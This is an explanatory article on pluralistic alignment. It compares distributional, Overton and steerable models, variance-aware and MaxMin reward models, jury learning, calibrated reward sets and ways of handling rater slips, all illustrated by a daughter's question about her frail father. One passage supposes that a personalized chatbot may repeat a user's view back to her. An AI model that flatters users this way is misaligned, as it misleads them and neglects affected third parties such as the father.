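*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. If the daughter asks about her frail father, such a model explains the case for respecting his refusal, for trying help at home and for moving him. A steerable model answers from a requested viewpoint, such as that of a nurse who has treated many falls. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 75% of people would defer to the father, it recommends deferring in about 75 of 100 conversations.

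A model that matches the spread of answers in a population is useful for predicting a survey, but the daughter has only one conversation, so her answer would be picked at random. The model would also reproduce the views of people who favor tricking the father into signing the papers, unless the developer removed them. An Overton-pluralistic model, which presents the range of reasonable answers, can leave that one out, but someone has to decide what is reasonable.

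*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models already match the opinions in their original training text to some extent before any preference training. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) observes that few papers try to train a model to match a population's values rather than measure how far it falls short. For Overton pluralism, an earlier system used several models to represent different communities and another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

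### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that estimate how people's scores for an answer are spread out. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats a person's score as a draw from a bell curve. The chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

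The model can't learn the spread of opinions from one 75 to 25 split, because doubling the gap between the means and both standard deviations leaves the probability unchanged. It has to learn the spread from comparisons with other answers. For example, a weak answer might have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a better one a mean of 0. The better answer should win 92% of the time if its standard deviation is also 0.5, but only 60% if people's opinions of it vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4.

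A developer can then train the language model on a low percentile of each answer's scores instead of the mean. The tenth percentile of the better answer is about −0.6 in the first case and −5.1 in the second, so training would avoid the divisive version. But raters who choose at random because an answer is too long to finish would also make its wins less predictable, and their guesses would be modeled as strong opinions. When every useful answer is divisive, training on a low percentile may also favor an answer that says very little.

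Collecting many judgments per item is expensive, so a developer might ask a language model to predict how raters would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. On the items that divided raters most, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of matched comparisons. Writing out their reasoning improved the ordinary chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons. Training on problems with one right answer may lead a model to predict a single answer even when raters disagree.

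### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach gives each group of raters its own reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, find the groups from raters' choices, without using their backgrounds. The developer sets the number of groups, and the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

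Once the groups are stable, the researchers train a single language model to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Suppose one group gets a reward of 1 from deferring to the father and 0 from moving him, and the other group gets the reverse. If the model defers with probability p, the groups get p and 1 − p, and the lower of the two is highest at p = 1/2. The result is the same whether the second group contains 25% of raters or 2%. If a compromise gives both groups 0.7, the model should always offer it.

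The researchers tested the method with raters simulated by GPT-4. The algorithm sorted 60 of them into the two correct groups within four rounds. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from two groups predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained models with the starting model on 50 prompts. Judged by the second group's standards, the MaxMin model beat the starting model 60% of the time, and a model trained with one reward on the ten-to-one mix beat it 45% of the time. A model trained with one reward on an equal mix is a fairer baseline, because the groups in the sorting test were equal in size, and it won 52% of the time. For two other pairs of groups, MaxMin's win rate was only two or three points higher than this baseline's, which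 could easily be chance with so few prompts.

The simulated raters suited the method because each followed the preferences of one group. Real people may side with one group on family duties and another on free speech. Raters who share any consistent habit can also form a group, so those who always pick the longer answer would have the same claim to protection as a religious minority.

The worst-off group is also hard to identify. Choices reveal only differences between scores, so the second group's reward model would predict its choices equally well if 1 were added to every score. But that group would then get 1 from deferring to the father and 2 from moving him. It would never be worse off than the first group, and the trained model would always defer. The developer therefore has to decide how to compare scores between groups before identifying the worst-off one. *MPO* (2025) also reports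 that the method's training is unstable and that fitting several reward models is expensive.

### Personal rewards and juries

Nobody supplies enough labels to train a large reward model for one person from scratch. Personal methods therefore usually share most of the model between people and learn a small set of numbers for each. In a simple version, person i's score for an answer is

r_i = w_i1 × f_1 + w_i2 × f_2 + …,

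where the shared part of the model measures features f, such as length or deference to a relative, and the weights w belong to the person.

Learning each user's preferences works well for tastes. If the daughter likes short answers, nobody else is harmed when she gets them. But a model that learns that she puts safety first may repeat her view back to her, and her father, who has to live with the decision, isn't the user. The method also assumes that people have steady preferences, but most participants in the kidney experiments changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

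Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how individual raters would judge an item and lets the developer choose whose predicted judgments count. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. On those figures, an average of 53% of a jury with six Black and six White members would call the reply unsafe, compared with 42% of a jury with two Black and ten White members, so the choice of jury would change the majority verdict.

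Using a random sample of raters is a similar choice, though no one has to defend it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the people a harm would affect most, either because fairness requires it or because those people know more about it. But jurors from the same group don't all agree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, race or politics. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33 to 0.44, so two jurors from a group may represent little more than their own views.

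### Sets of rewards that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid both groups and rater identities. They train a set of reward models, each with a weight, so that the weighted share preferring A to B matches the share of raters who do. For each pair, the error is

(share of reward models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²,

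and the researchers average this over all pairs. On a 75 to 25 split, a single reward model that prefers A has an error of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Two reward models that prefer different answers, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, have an error of zero.

Finding a set of reward models that exactly matches how raters split is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate set can be small. If each of k randomly chosen raters had a reward model that reproduced their choices, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 raters would bring the typical error down to ten percentage points or less. In experiments, the researchers' sets matched raters' splits better than the best possible single reward model.

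Halpern and colleagues suggest using a weighted set of reward functions for any of the three aims. A chatbot could show answers from several models trained on different rewards, let the user choose one of the models, or pick one at random according to the weights.

The models in the set need not represent views that anyone holds. Suppose half the raters would defer to the father, and half would write the niece's untrue thank-you note. The splits would look the same whether these were the same people or entirely different people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the real mix of preferences can't be recovered from such data, and they aim only to match the splits. Matching them is enough for sampling answers to one question, but a user who picks one of these models as a consistent moral outlook may get a combination of views that no rater holds.

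The researchers also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, but their guarantee is weak when raters are divided. If raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, even the best single reward model disagrees with a random rater 25% of the time. Under one setting of their theorem, a reward model would then count as an outlier only if it disagreed more than 75% of the time, and removing such outliers could still leave the set's typical error as high as 50 percentage points. Unusually frequent disagreement is also a poor reason to exclude a view, since a conscientious minority may disagree that often.

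### Does keeping disagreement change the trained model?

Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect a model's behavior. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. The researchers trained seven small language models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

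| Treatment of disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging the ratings, which removes the record of disagreement, worked about as well. The benefit may have come from using information from every rater, including how strongly they felt, rather than from keeping their differences.

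Majority voting was also a weak baseline. On a five-point scale, no rating is most common when two raters differ or when three raters all differ. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may explain why majority voting did little better than picking a rating at random. Using only the unanimous pairs gave the worst results, but these were only about 15% of pairs, or roughly 260 examples, compared with 5,475 individual ratings.

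Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents people better. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on White participants' ratings higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Yet Black participants had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had. The models trained on Black participants' ratings may have followed a different idea of emotional awareness, which a single judge would count as a failure. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes a related problem in decisions made for organizations. In one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they scored very differently on how well their decision process matched the organization's, so accuracy didn't show which values they were applying.

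### Slips preserved as values

Ghafouri and colleagues object that pluralistic methods try to represent differing preferences without checking that raters' preferences differ. This objection applies to calibrated sets. If every rater picks A three times in four, the method gives 25% of the weight to a reward model that prefers B, and a developer could train a chatbot to represent a minority that doesn't exist.

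When slips are uniform, developers can correct for them without excluding anyone. Let s be the share of raters who choose B, q the share whose settled choice is B, and e the chance of a slip. Then

s = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, so q = (s − e) / (1 − 2e).

If raters contradict themselves 14% of the time on a retest, the chance that any one rating is a slip, e, is about 0.076. Correcting for slips reduces an observed minority of 25% to about 21%, and one of 10% to about 3%. Methods that protect small minorities are therefore the most likely to preserve slips as if they were real disagreement.

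The simplest alternative is to discard inconsistent raters, but that may exclude people who are undecided for good reasons. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters always pick A, 10 always pick B, and 70 are torn and choose at random. Using everyone's choices gives a split of about 55 to 45. Using only the consistent raters gives 67 to 33, which wrongly suggests that most people have a firm view. Neither split shows that 70% of raters find the choice hard, which may be the most useful information to give a chatbot.

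Discarding inconsistent judgments also removes hard cases, since people are least consistent when the choice is close. It can also make the standard stricter or more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as more harmful, so a developer who kept only that half would be choosing a stricter policy. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Filtering therefore wouldn't exclude an obvious social group, but it could still exclude people with a particular outlook, such as a more lenient view of harm.

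The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ghafouri and colleagues want to exclude or give less weight to answers with no opinion behind them, but they accept that preferences formed on the spot carry some information. They also say that nobody knows yet whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces better reward models. Recording "torn" as an answer would keep these raters in the data without counting them as a faction.

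### Agreed standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than treating preferences as the target.

Their example is a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, so adding up preferences would favor allowing it. But a standard that everyone could accept might let copyright holders refuse, even though they are few.

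People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can often use separate systems when nobody else is affected. Where one person's system can harm others, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also argue that people can agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. When negotiation is impractical, they suggest following rules that people would hypothetically agree to. This again requires predicting what people would conclude after ideal reflection, which is difficult.

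AI companies already write standards of this kind. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to give balanced information on political questions, to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and generally not to volunteer political opinions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models to describe significant viewpoints fairly.

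Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from around the world, compared their views with its Model Spec and made some changes to the document. These exercises gave people a say about general rules as well as individual answers, but the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the replies.

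A rule for questions without consensus works only if the developer can tell which questions those are. A question isn't contested just because confusing instructions produced a 75 to 25 split, or because people disagree about a fact they could look up.

Edelman and colleagues criticize both Anthropic's training on written principles and the Model Spec for stating values as text without explaining what a value is. They argue that vague principles need constant patching when new cases arise. In one failure they describe, an automated moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

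For cases that need a single decision, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the judges' dissents. A developer could similarly publish a disputed rule along with the strongest objection to it. The objection wouldn't change the chatbot's current behavior, but it would give later reviewers a reason to reconsider the rule.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

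The table below lists a treatment for each cause of disagreement, and what to use in training afterwards.

| Cause of disagreement | What to do | What to use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters read the task differently | Rewrite the task and ask again | The new labels |
| Slips | Repeat the question or add raters | The majority, or a split corrected for slips |
| No opinion, or two considerations that nearly balance | Let raters say so | A tie, or answers that explain the trade-off |
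| Different factual beliefs | Add the facts | Labels given with the facts |
| First reactions | Invite reflection, then ask again weeks later | Changes that last |
| Taste | Let users choose | Personal rewards |
| Lasting value difference that mainly affects the user | Represent the split | A range of answers, or a model the user can steer |
| Lasting value difference that affects other people | Decide by a fair procedure | One published standard, with dissents recorded |

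The order of the checks matters. Repeating a badly written question only shows whether raters misunderstand it consistently. Asking raters to reflect before giving them the facts may lead them to argue carefully from a mistaken belief.

Consider how this would work for the care-home question, using invented figures. A hundred raters choose between an answer that respects the father's refusal and one that urges the daughter to move him. At first, 75 choose to respect his refusal and 25 choose to move him. The researchers then make four changes:

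| Stage | Respect refusal | Move him | Neither is better | Changed between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 75 | 25 | – | – |
| Clearer task, with "neither" allowed | 66 | 19 | 15 | – |
| Facts added | 70 | 14 | 16 | – |
| Same question two weeks later | 62 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| After reflection and another wait | 63 | 9 | 16 | 12 |

In the clearer task, raters decide what the chatbot should tell this daughter, because some had been deciding what they would do with their own parents. The added facts are that the father has fallen twice, understands the risk, shows no sign of dementia and could get help at home. The later sessions show that 12 people keep changing their answers. On reflection, three settled raters move towards respecting his refusal and two move away from it.

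The first round split 25 to 75 on moving him. Of those 100 people, nine are settled in favor, 63 are settled against, and 28 are torn or unsettled. Rewards calibrated to the first round would have given the case for moving him the weight of 25 people, nearly three times the number of its settled supporters.

The researchers next ask whether each side would accept an answer that explains the father's right to refuse, the danger of another fall, and the option of trying help at home first. If nearly everyone would, the chatbot can give that answer, which also suits the raters who are torn. The daughter can set its length and tone and ask for the strongest case for moving him.

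Some of the nine may still object that the chatbot should press the daughter to move her father whether he agrees or not. Since the father would bear the consequences, neither the daughter's settings nor a lottery weighted by the number of raters on each side should decide this. The developer could put the rule to a panel that includes frail older people, family carers and nurses, publish its decision and reasons, and record the objection.

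These checks take 500 judgments for one pair of answers, while most datasets collect between one and five. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest repeating small subsets of items. A developer could run all the checks on a few dozen pairs of each kind, such as refusals, medical advice and jokes, and use the results to decide how to handle the rest. The developer could skip most of the checks for pairs that differ only in length and spend more on questions like the daughter's.
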